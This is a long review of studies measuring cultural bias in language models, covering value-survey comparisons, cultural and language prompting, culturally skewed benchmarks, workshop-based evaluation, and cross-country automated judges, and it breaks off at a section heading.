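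Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text, with its responses rated mostly by North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far more concentrated on a single option than those of any public. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

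*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) sampled 1,000 answers per WVS question from an OpenAI model and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations for which the study had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant nations gave answers less like the model's, with a correlation of −0.70.

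Atari and colleagues describe this as a bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) people. They also found it in a test of thinking style. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", WEIRD people more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, while others more often pair hair with shampoo, because people use them together. The model's choices were closest to those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish respondents. But even the nearest country can still differ greatly from the model, which was an outlier compared with all the human populations in two of the main statistical patterns in the WVS data.

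In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used only ten questions, which place a country on a well-known map of values. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression and resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

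The prompt in that study told the models to answer as "an average human being". The average human being doesn't have the values typical of Finland, so the result is harder to excuse as a harmless preference. The prompt also means that the study measured how the models describe a typical person, which may differ from the assumptions in their replies when someone asks for help with an email.

### Newer models and indistinct portraits

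The models in those studies are obsolete, but newer models still show the same lean. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models the 24-question survey behind Hofstede's six dimensions and compared their answers with those of six countries. When the prompt named no country, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest of all, and the two DeepSeek models were the farthest from China. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, though they might well have been closer to another country if the study had included more.

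Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models, nine of them small and open. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, fell in its self-expression half. Two of the Chinese models scored as so secular that they fell outside the plotted area. This again suggests that a model can lean Western without resembling any Western country.

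Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten American and Chinese models to answer Hofstede's survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' portraits of the countries were much more alike than the real countries are, and scored near the middle of almost every dimension. India seemed to be portrayed best simply because its real scores are close to the world average.

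To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the all-country average by the models' distance from that country. A program that ignored the country's name and always gave the average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13 and Bangladesh 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so by this measure the models did worse on them than that program would.

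Some of this may come from the questionnaire. Researchers choose the constant that Hofstede's formulas add to each dimension. Luther and Brown set the constants so that scores centred on 50, while another team set them to zero. A different constant shifts every portrait by the same amount, which changes its distance from the published national scores but can't explain why the portraits are so alike.

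### Three assumptions behind the method

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most thorough critique of these comparisons. It argues that they assume stability (trivial features of the test don't affect the result), extrapolability (agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others) and steerability (a prompt can reliably make a model answer like members of a given culture). The paper tests these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time.

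To test stability, the researchers took 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The effect of these changes was often greater than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Another stability test looked for values that models might reveal through their choices without stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models being tested rated which applicant they preferred. The effect of asking for reasons before the rating varied greatly between dimensions. It was large for preferences between long-term and short-term styles (0.77 on the study's measure) and almost zero for preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career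 coach also changed some preferences considerably.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using all six Hofstede dimensions, then again using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched those from the full set barely better than chance. This was true of both the models' simulated answers and the human data, so the result is mainly a warning against generalizing about human cultures from one or two dimensions, since two countries can agree about hierarchy and differ about almost everything else. The match inevitably improved with more dimensions, because the smaller sets then shared more of the full set.

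To test steerability, they prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the human answers, the ratio was still 1.94. The answers of almost any other country would have been a better guess at the target country's answers than the model's were.

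The ratio probably exaggerates the failure. A country's score averages many people's answers, whereas a model that always picks the same option can't score between options. On a four-point scale, the possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If a country's average is 0.5, the closest possible answer is about 0.17 away, which is more than the typical difference between countries. Results with the optimised prompt show that much of the remaining distance depended on how the researchers asked.

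Khan and colleagues also revisited a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. With a four-point scale that forced a choice, they too found a ranking of countries. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This refutes the idea that the ranking reflected a fixed preference. It doesn't prove that the model is impartial when it has no midpoint to choose, as would be the case if a hospital used it to rank patients.

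### What survives

Several teams have found the same broad lean with different questionnaires, distance measures and models, and Nguyen and Ahmad found it again while criticising the method. There is also some evidence in models' hidden states. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured the distances between 43 countries in these states and compared them with the distances in the WVS. The correlation was higher than pure noise would produce, ranging from 0.28 to 0.54 depending on the model and layer, against 0.25 for geographical distance alone. The lean isn't universal, however. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

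A model's exact position does not survive. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 map units. That is more than half the distance Tao and colleagues reported between GPT-4o and Jordan. To decide when a result is worth interpreting, Nguyen and Ahmad propose a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation across repeated runs + variation across rewordings) ÷ variation between models

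Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.5 across runs and by 1 across rewordings, and the average answers of different models vary by 1.2. Dividing the variation within the model (0.5 + 1) by the variation between models (1.2) gives a ratio of 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise within a model is larger than the signal, which is the difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question, and for GPT-4o on six questions out of ten.

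Their definition of signal limits what the ratio can show. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio enormous, even though researchers would know the models' shared position very well. The test is therefore useful for assessing claims that one model is more Western than another, but it doesn't count against the claim that they all lean the same way.

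A defender of survey comparisons could add that people's answers also depend on the order and wording of questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites research in which models' sensitivity to wording resembled human response biases. Khan and colleagues compared the effect of layout on models' answers with differences between countries, but the comparison would have been fairer if they had also measured how much the same layout changes affect people's answers.

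Comparing two countries' scores on a human survey assumes that the questions measure the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. *GYROval* (2026) reports that a leading WVS index of "emancipative values" lacks this property across cultures, except for its questions on matters such as abortion and divorce, and that scholars disagree about how much this matters. If the index measures different things in Jordan and Sweden, a model's distance from each country's score is hard to interpret.

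Defenders can fix much of this. They can ask each question in many wordings and orders, report the spread as well as the average, include a neutral option, and publish their analysis plan in advance, as Khan and colleagues recommend. They can also check whether a model puts countries in the right order on a dimension, since that order doesn't depend on the constant chosen. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) combines questionnaire items with questions about concrete situations and samples up to 20 answers per item, in local languages as well as English.

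The concrete situations matter most, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Tao and colleagues warn that people's WVS answers correlate with their behaviour, but that we can't assume the same of a model. A model's answer about "greater respect for authority" doesn't show whether its draft to a department head in Seoul will keep the seasonal greeting. Free text is closer to what users receive, although someone has to score it, which brings its own difficulties.

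### Changing the language of the prompt

Most evidence suggests that prompting a model in another language doesn't bring its opinions closer to those of that language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers didn't move closer to those populations' opinions. Its answers in Russian were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and concluded that being good at a language doesn't guarantee a good match with its speakers' values.

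Models' answers vary with the language used, but seldom in a way that matches cultural differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements varied meaningfully between languages but did not reproduce the differences between the countries concerned. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined political neutrality across 16 languages and 14 topics. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or reversed on another. When the researchers grouped languages by the models' behaviour, the groups had almost nothing in common with the "civilisations" into which the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the world.

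There are exceptions. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, models rated a friend's depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research had found the same pattern in people. A bilingual user could therefore get different advice depending on the language they used.

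The most ambitious Chinese–English experiment, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compared American systems (GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3) with Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG) on eight tasks for which psychologists have reported differences between East Asians and North Americans. Each system did each task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Results should differ by country of origin if models reflect their makers' culture, and by prompt language if they behave like bilingual people who shift between cultures.

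A model's origin reproduced the human pattern on only seven of 18 measures, and the prompt's language on only eight. East Asians tend to include more background objects when they draw a landscape, yet DALL-E 3 drew 11.5 objects on average and iRAG 8.1. When describing a picture, however, ERNIE mentioned more objects than GPT-4o (12.3 against 8.7). Chinese prompts led to more objects in the drawings but fewer in the descriptions. In a test like the one with shampoo and beard, ERNIE made fewer of the typically East Asian pairings in Chinese than in English.

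Some results did not resemble those of any human group. Asked in English how often it would ideally like to feel various calm, pleasant states, ERNIE gave the maximum rating every time. Hu and colleagues call this "service persona camouflage" and attribute it to post-training, which they say makes the model uniformly cheerful. They propose the term "machine culture" for patterns that come from neither the developers' culture nor the user's language.

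This is a fair description of the results, but the experiment doesn't establish the explanation. Hu and colleagues didn't test any model before its post-training, so they can't show that post-training removed the variation. They also compared only one American and one Chinese system for each type of task, so they can't separate the effect of national origin from other differences between the two products. Other comparisons have found the expected differences. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models put harmony first. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct perspectives in ChatGPT and ErnieBot. Origin seems to matter for some tasks and models, but nobody can yet predict which.

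### "This" and "that"

Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested "this" and "that", two of the most common words in any language, instead of asking about values. In the test, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and a third in the middle. The respondent plays Ava and says, "Eat that plate of fruit." Someone eats it, and the respondent has to say which plates still have fruit.

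Of the English speakers, 81.5% answered as if the plate near Irie had gone. Only 52% of the Chinese speakers did, and most of the others thought the plate near Ava had gone. When it was Irie who said "this plate", 86% of the Chinese speakers took Irie's point of view, compared with 62.5% of the English speakers. These figures come from 80 people, 40 for each language. Another 240 people answered control versions that used words such as "my" and "your".

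Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not reproduce this contrast. They often answered that all three plates still had fruit, as if nobody had eaten anything. Almost no human gave this answer, but Qwen3 Max gave it in more than half of the cases in both languages.

Wang and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English-centred way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did answer differently in the two languages. When Ava said "that plate", it chose "all of the above" 44% of the time in English and 66% in Chinese. But these differences didn't match those between human speakers. The models also failed to match English speakers, so it is hard to say that they reasoned like them. The experiment does show that a model can be fluent in Chinese without understanding a word as basic as "that" the way a Chinese speaker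 does.

### Naming a country or a speaker

Cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as or for a member of a named culture, generally works better than changing the language of the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in a given country, the mean distance between its answers and the countries' survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 29% of countries it didn't fall, and for Finland, which the model's default answers had closely matched, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

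Similarly, when Luther and Brown told the eight models to answer as French people, the models' combined distance from France grew by 13.6%, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. Across the six countries overall, however, cultural prompting brought seven of the eight models closer. Of those seven, Mistral Large, which had started farthest away, improved the most, and GPT-4.1 improved the least, by about 4%. The eighth, Llama 3.1, got 27% worse.

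A prompt can also move a model's answers in the right direction but much too far, replacing a country's range of opinion with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of Russians chose that answer. When the prompt asked how a Russian would respond, that probability rose to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians had chosen, received 0.5%. The model's explanation cited Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

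The way the prompt mentions the country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They asked each question in four ways: in the country's language with no other cue, with a statement that the user is from the country, with an instruction to answer as a person from there, and with a request to predict what such a person would say. The table shows how much closer each version brought the answers to the real population's, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English with no cue. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

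| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. The models seem to contain more information about national opinion than their role-play answers reflect. The gains are still small. GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away from the human answers, and prediction closed about a fifth of that gap. Prediction could not have closed the whole gap, because each response was a single answer and populations are divided. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either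 answer is 0.5 away.

The improvement was mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, where national differences are well known. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Jordan gained the most from prediction in three of the four models, and prompting also worked very well for Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. A prompt can help a lot when a country is far from the default and has a clear public image, neither of which is true of Finland.

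Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on nationality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds personas from individuals' positions on particular values. This avoids treating all Jordanians alike, but it requires information about individuals that a chatbot normally lacks.

All these studies use questionnaires. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares the two methods of steering on requests for advice, which are much closer to what people want from a chatbot. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language forum. In one version, the model answered in another language, such as Korean or Turkish, and the researchers translated the answer back into English. In the other, it answered in English as a "native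 speaker" of that language.

One question came from someone whose boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. As a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. In the twelve languages other than English, the personas used more words of warmth and support, but their advice was less concrete and helped less with planning.

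The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a gentler approach such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% as a native-speaker persona, and 28.8% when they worked in the other language. The persona shifted the rate about a third as much as the language did. The result held when Won and Hu reworded the persona and when they kept only the most accurate translations.

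This result doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys, where naming a country did more than changing the language. Won and Hu measured only how far the advice moved, while Wedgwood and colleagues measured whether answers moved towards real people's. In the surveys, too, changing the language altered many answers without bringing them closer to people's on average. Won and Hu had no human answers to compare with, and they say their results aren't evidence about how speakers of these languages behave. The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum, and a Korean speaker might not have posted about the boyfriend's remark on a public website.

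## Cultural assumptions in benchmarks and automated judges

The benchmark scores that companies publish when they release a model usually come from exams in subjects such as law and medicine, programming exercises and sets of everyday requests, and rarely from opinion surveys. Developers mostly treat the exams, exercises and requests as unrelated to culture.

### An exam with an American syllabus

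MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Its questions came from English-language sources, but developers often translate them by machine and report the score as a measure of ability in other languages. The translated questions keep their original subject matter, so a Yoruba version still tests knowledge of American law.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) worked with 200 annotators to review 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English to answer correctly. For 792 questions (28%), at least half of those who reviewed the question said it did. These included 442 of the 650 humanities questions but only 23 of the 950 in science, technology and mathematics. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and almost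 three-quarters of the Western questions were about the United States.

"Culturally sensitive" is a broad label here, since more than half of these questions needed only geographical knowledge. The correct answer to a question about an American river is the same in Lagos. The bias lies in which facts the exam covers, since a model that knew Nigerian law as well as American law would get no credit for knowing Nigerian law. One whole subject, moral scenarios, counted as sensitive because its instructions specify that US moral standards apply.

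Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, all now out of date, in 42 languages. They compared the ranking on the whole sample with the rankings on the sensitive questions and on the rest. The ranking on the sensitive questions differed from the whole-sample ranking by an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language, totalling 7.3 places. The ranking on the rest differed by an average of 3.4 changes, totalling 3.7 places.

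This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of culture. The non-sensitive questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will inevitably resemble the overall one. The humanities also supply 56% of the sensitive questions and only 10% of the rest, so a model that moves up may just be better at history than at chemistry. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the mix of subjects. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, models scored lower on the sensitive ones, and the researchers report that performance still varied more on them. Their advice to publish the two scores separately is sensible however large the effect is.

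Translation can also distort a score. On sensitive questions in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with machine translations than with human ones, probably because they had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. A developer who tested only with machine translations would overestimate how well these models understand the Yoruba that people write.

### Assumptions outside the questions

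Oh and colleagues look for cultural assumptions in the rest of the test: the choice of task, the scoring, the language and the form of the interaction. Their paper is a position paper, so it draws on other people's measurements.

Developers often choose benchmark tasks based on what people already ask chatbots. In WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, 53.7% of the queries are in English and 21.6% of the IP addresses are American. Millions of non-native speakers need help polishing their English, but mainstream benchmarks mostly overlook this task.

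Scoring against a single right answer penalises equally valid alternatives. Marks for "well-structured" writing depend on which structure the rubric favours. Western readers often prefer a concise, linear argument, while some East Asian traditions favour a more dialectical one, and a rubric built for the first will mark down the second. Accuracy scores can also hide a narrow default. Models asked about West Java kept naming the same local dish, *seblak*, and because each answer could be correct by itself, the problem is visible only when the answers are compared.

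Researchers who compare a model's performance across languages usually check whether it gets the same facts right in each. These checks don't penalize a model for opening a Korean answer with the equivalent of "Good question!", although the phrase is awkward in Korean conversation.

Finally, a typical test consists of complete, explicit requests, each in one language. People who make requests indirectly, or mix two languages in a message, may get worse answers unless they learn to write the way the model expects. Oh and colleagues call this a "cultural prompt engineering tax". The tax is plausible, since there is evidence that models understand mixed-language text less well. But its size is unknown, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied how other differences in conversational style affect performance.

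### Tests of culture and their faults

Benchmarks that set out to measure culture have problems of their own. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks and found four ways of framing culture:

- **Knowledge:** BLEnD contains questions about everyday life in 16 countries.
- **Preference:** in NormAd, the model judges whether behaviour in etiquette scenarios from 75 countries is acceptable.
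- **Dynamics**, meaning what people do and express in a particular situation: CuLEmo tests how well a model understands emotions across cultures.
- **Bias:** BBQ checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions.

Most of the prominent benchmarks use the knowledge or preference framing. The analysis also identifies six recurring faults.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Taking text from a few websites | Social Chemistry 101, a collection of social norms, draws on Reddit, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban |
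| Treating countries as cultures | CulturalAtlas contains statements that begin "In Chinese culture..." |
| Treating a few annotators as spokespeople | SeaExam, a test for South-East Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Reducing morality to survey scores | MoralBench relies on a theory that psychologists developed from Western, educated samples |
| Assuming that a group agrees | Social Chemistry 101 records people's different reasons, but models learn the most common answer |
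| Removing context | BBQ presents stereotypes without the social history behind them |

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand for close reading and don't claim that the selection is representative. Their summary table lists 21 names instead of 20, and they mark all but one as having the first fault. They don't mark BBQ for missing context, although their text gives it as an example of that fault. The six faults are more useful as a checklist for people building a benchmark than as a measure of how common each fault is.

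Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, identify another fault and measure its effect. BLEnD's builders reused questions by translating them and changing the country, which produced a question about what Chinese people eat as the main dish at Thanksgiving. More importantly, the questions name the country, which people seldom do when they talk to a chatbot. Questions that name the country cannot show which one the model would have assumed.

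The researchers therefore had nine Portuguese students write questions without such clues, for example asking in what year the republican revolution took place. Each question had to have a different answer in Portugal than in other Portuguese-speaking countries. Models answered the resulting 327 questions with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

| Model | Correct with the question alone | Correct with the instruction |
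|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gervásio 70B (Llama trained further for Portuguese) | 39.8% | 60.9% |

On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, the same instruction changed these models' scores by less than two percentage points. Gervásio did better than Llama only without the instruction. Its extra training seems to have changed its default country more than its knowledge of Portugal, and a benchmark that always names the country can't detect such a change.

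The new test also has weaknesses. Most of its questions are still about national facts, such as who the first king was. The students looked for questions that ChatGPT got wrong, which partly explains the low scores. When a question could have come from Brazil, a model may help more by asking which country the user means than by assuming Portugal.

### Thick evaluation

The builders of all these benchmarks decide in advance what a good answer is. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) let the people portrayed decide. The name comes from Geertz's term "thick description". In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a thick description of a wink includes whether it was a signal to a friend, a parody or a rehearsal.

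The study involved 37 people: 15 in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. They wrote prompts for an image generator, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the images individually, then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation".

The participants found five kinds of problems with the images. An image could be incorrect, like the failed attempts to depict the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure. Something could be missing, as when a set of pictures of an island had no beaches. An image could lack specificity, for example by showing a northern Indian sari where the viewer expected a Marathi one. It could be incoherent, for example by showing people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship where nobody would go boating. It could also have the wrong connotations,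 as when a Pakistani participant complained that every man shown had a beard and pointed out that another man in the room didn't.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted to see. Some Pakistanis thought pictures of women in traditional dress made the country look backward, while others thought they still reflected some women and were worth keeping. One participant said officials would want flattering images, but residents wanted to see the stray cats and electricity poles. A participant from Kashmir said that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it only shows more of the majority.

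The discussions showed that cultural knowledge varies within a country. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described ten days of Nauroz celebrations, with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another had never heard of anyone celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Being Pakistani is therefore not enough to qualify a rater to judge every picture of Pakistan.

Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluation to complement cheaper methods. Those methods can catch some errors. A program can compare a picture of the Lotus Tower with photographs, and once someone has pointed out that people don't go boating at a gurdwara, anyone can check pictures for boats. Connotations are harder to turn into a checklist, because one picture of a bearded man is unremarkable, and only the whole set of pictures suggests a stereotype. The study covered only images, and it didn't test whether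 a second group would reach the same verdicts. A developer would need to know that before using workshops to compare two models.

### Automated judges in twelve countries

Workshops are slow, so many developers have one model grade another. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) examined how this works across countries. They adapted Bloom, an open-source program from Anthropic in which models write test scenarios, play the user and score the conversation. Scores range from 1, meaning an unwanted behaviour is absent, to 10, meaning it is strongly present. The study covered six behaviours, including political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions.

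To find out how people draw the line, Ayad and colleagues recruited 60 annotators, five for each of 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 31 short vignettes per country, and the annotators decided whether the AI in each one showed the behaviour, partly showed it or didn't, for a total of 1,860 labels. The vignettes covered 11 questions, such as whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it. In a Philippine example, the user blames an illness on *usog*, a folk explanation. The AI rejects this as a medical cause but helps the user keep a log of the symptoms.

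Only one of the 11 questions got the same majority answer in all 12 countries. For instance, in some scenarios that invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the AI was stereotyping, while majorities elsewhere said it was doing so only partly or not at all.

Some of this variation may be chance, because people in the same country often disagreed. Agreement within countries was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.15 in the United Kingdom and 0.10 in France, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose everyone in every country had the same 60% chance of answering yes to a question, and each country supplied 15 independent labels, roughly the number per question in this study. The majority answer would be the same in all 12 countries only about 6% of the time, even though the countries didn't differ. If the chance of a yes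 were 70%, the majorities would match about half the time.

A more serious problem is that each country's annotators read different vignettes, so a strict verdict from Pakistan could mean that Pakistanis are stricter or that the AI behaved worse in the Pakistani vignettes. Claude had also written a justification for each possible label, which may have influenced the annotators' choices. Ayad and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving all the groups some of the same vignettes.

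The main experiment used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which had matched the human majority on 67.7% of the vignettes. The judge models in general tended to miss differences between countries. The experiment tested 13 models, each on nine scenarios per behaviour with no country specified and nine more for each country.

The largest gap was in Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for political bias. It averaged 8.78 in the scenarios without a country and 2.72 across the 12 countries, a difference of 6.06 points (95% confidence interval 5.32 to 6.78). A developer would conclude that the model was severely biased after running only the scenarios without a country, but would find almost no bias after running only the Egyptian ones, where it scored 1.2.

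The cause of the gap is much less clear. The scenarios' topics changed with the framing. Those without a country tended to involve the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history. Claude may really be more biased about American politics. But the model that wrote the scenarios may also have made those set outside the West less provocative, or the judge may miss the slant in an account of Egyptian politics and so score a biased answer as neutral. Eleven of the 13 models got lower bias scores on average when the scenarios named a country, so the cause is probably not specific to Claude.

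Most of the other gaps were small or uncertain. The confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and chance alone would explain about four of those. Ayad and colleagues have shown that a culture-free test can be badly misleading, but not that such tests usually are.

Everything in the study was in English. It describes its 12 countries as major English-speaking countries, which fits Australia better than Egypt or France. A German arguing about politics with a chatbot will probably do it in German, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

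### Judging the support for an interpretation

Annotators who disagree this much may not be mistaken, in which case the majority's label is a poor standard for a judge to match. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose a different standard borrowed from literary studies. Two scholars can prefer different readings of a text and still recognise that both are well supported, or agree that a third contradicts the text.

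Their example comes from "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation. The narrator then describes ordinary streets, without the gold and precious stones of the Bible. A reader might connect the heavenly image with Madam Bæk's failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Either way, the reader has to explain why she accepts the city as it is, and why the narrator, rather than Madam Bæk, makes the comparison.

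A multiple-choice question would have to declare one of these readings correct. Hershcovich and colleagues would instead ask a model what the comparison contributes to the portrait of Madam Bæk, and have scholars make three separate judgements about its answer. The scholars would check for plain errors, such as a claim that the story describes streets of gold. They would assess how well the answer connects accurate evidence to its conclusion and deals with alternatives, and say how plausible they find the reading. The mortality and comedy readings can both be true, so each would get its own grade, and the record would include every scholar's marks and reasons instead of an average.

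Scholars would also challenge the model's answer. A good model should revise a weak claim when given new evidence, but keep a well-supported one when the scholar only disagrees. These challenges would help distinguish interpretation from the habit of agreeing with the user. Less familiar works would make better tests, because a model may have memorised commentary on famous ones.

### Can such judgements be reliable and affordable?

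Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their method to be reliable. To test it, several scholars could mark the same answers independently. If the idea is right, they will agree more about support than about plausibility, and will sometimes give high marks for support to readings they reject. If the two marks always rise and fall together, the scholars are probably rewarding conclusions they like. Even good agreement would have limits, because people with the same training share conventions about what counts as evidence, and Hershcovich and colleagues note that these conventions can exclude other voices.

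Cost is the bigger obstacle. The final round of annotation in CuBEs cost $3,022.50, or about $1.60 per label, but the annotators only had to read a short text and choose one of three options. A scholar who has to check quotations and weigh alternatives might need half an hour per answer. If three scholars each read 200 answers from one model, that would take 300 hours, and comparing 13 models would take 3,900. A publisher choosing one model for a project might manage a small version of this, but a developer that releases several models a year would struggle.

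An automated judge could take over part of the work, though perhaps not checking facts, which seems the easiest part. In a study of summaries of 19th-century Scandinavian novels that Hershcovich and colleagues cite, automated assessment was less dependable on factual accuracy and setting. Its judgments can also reflect cultural assumptions, as Oh and colleagues warn. As a reasonable compromise, scholars could mark a sample of answers, and developers could use the automated judge only for the kinds of question on which it matches the scholars. They would have to repeat this check for each language and period, because a rubric that works for Danish fiction may not suit Korean correspondence.

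Like surveys, interpretive evaluation doesn't show whether a model will use what it knows. A model could explain the Korean seasonal greeting perfectly and still leave it out of a draft.

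## What happens to users far from the default

If a model leaves the seasonal greeting out of a draft, an employee in Seoul can put it back. How much harm a default does therefore depends partly on how people edit the draft, and researchers have begun to study this by watching people write with AI. So far they have measured changes in individual texts. Larger claims, such as that whole cultures will come to write alike, are still mostly predictions.

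### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

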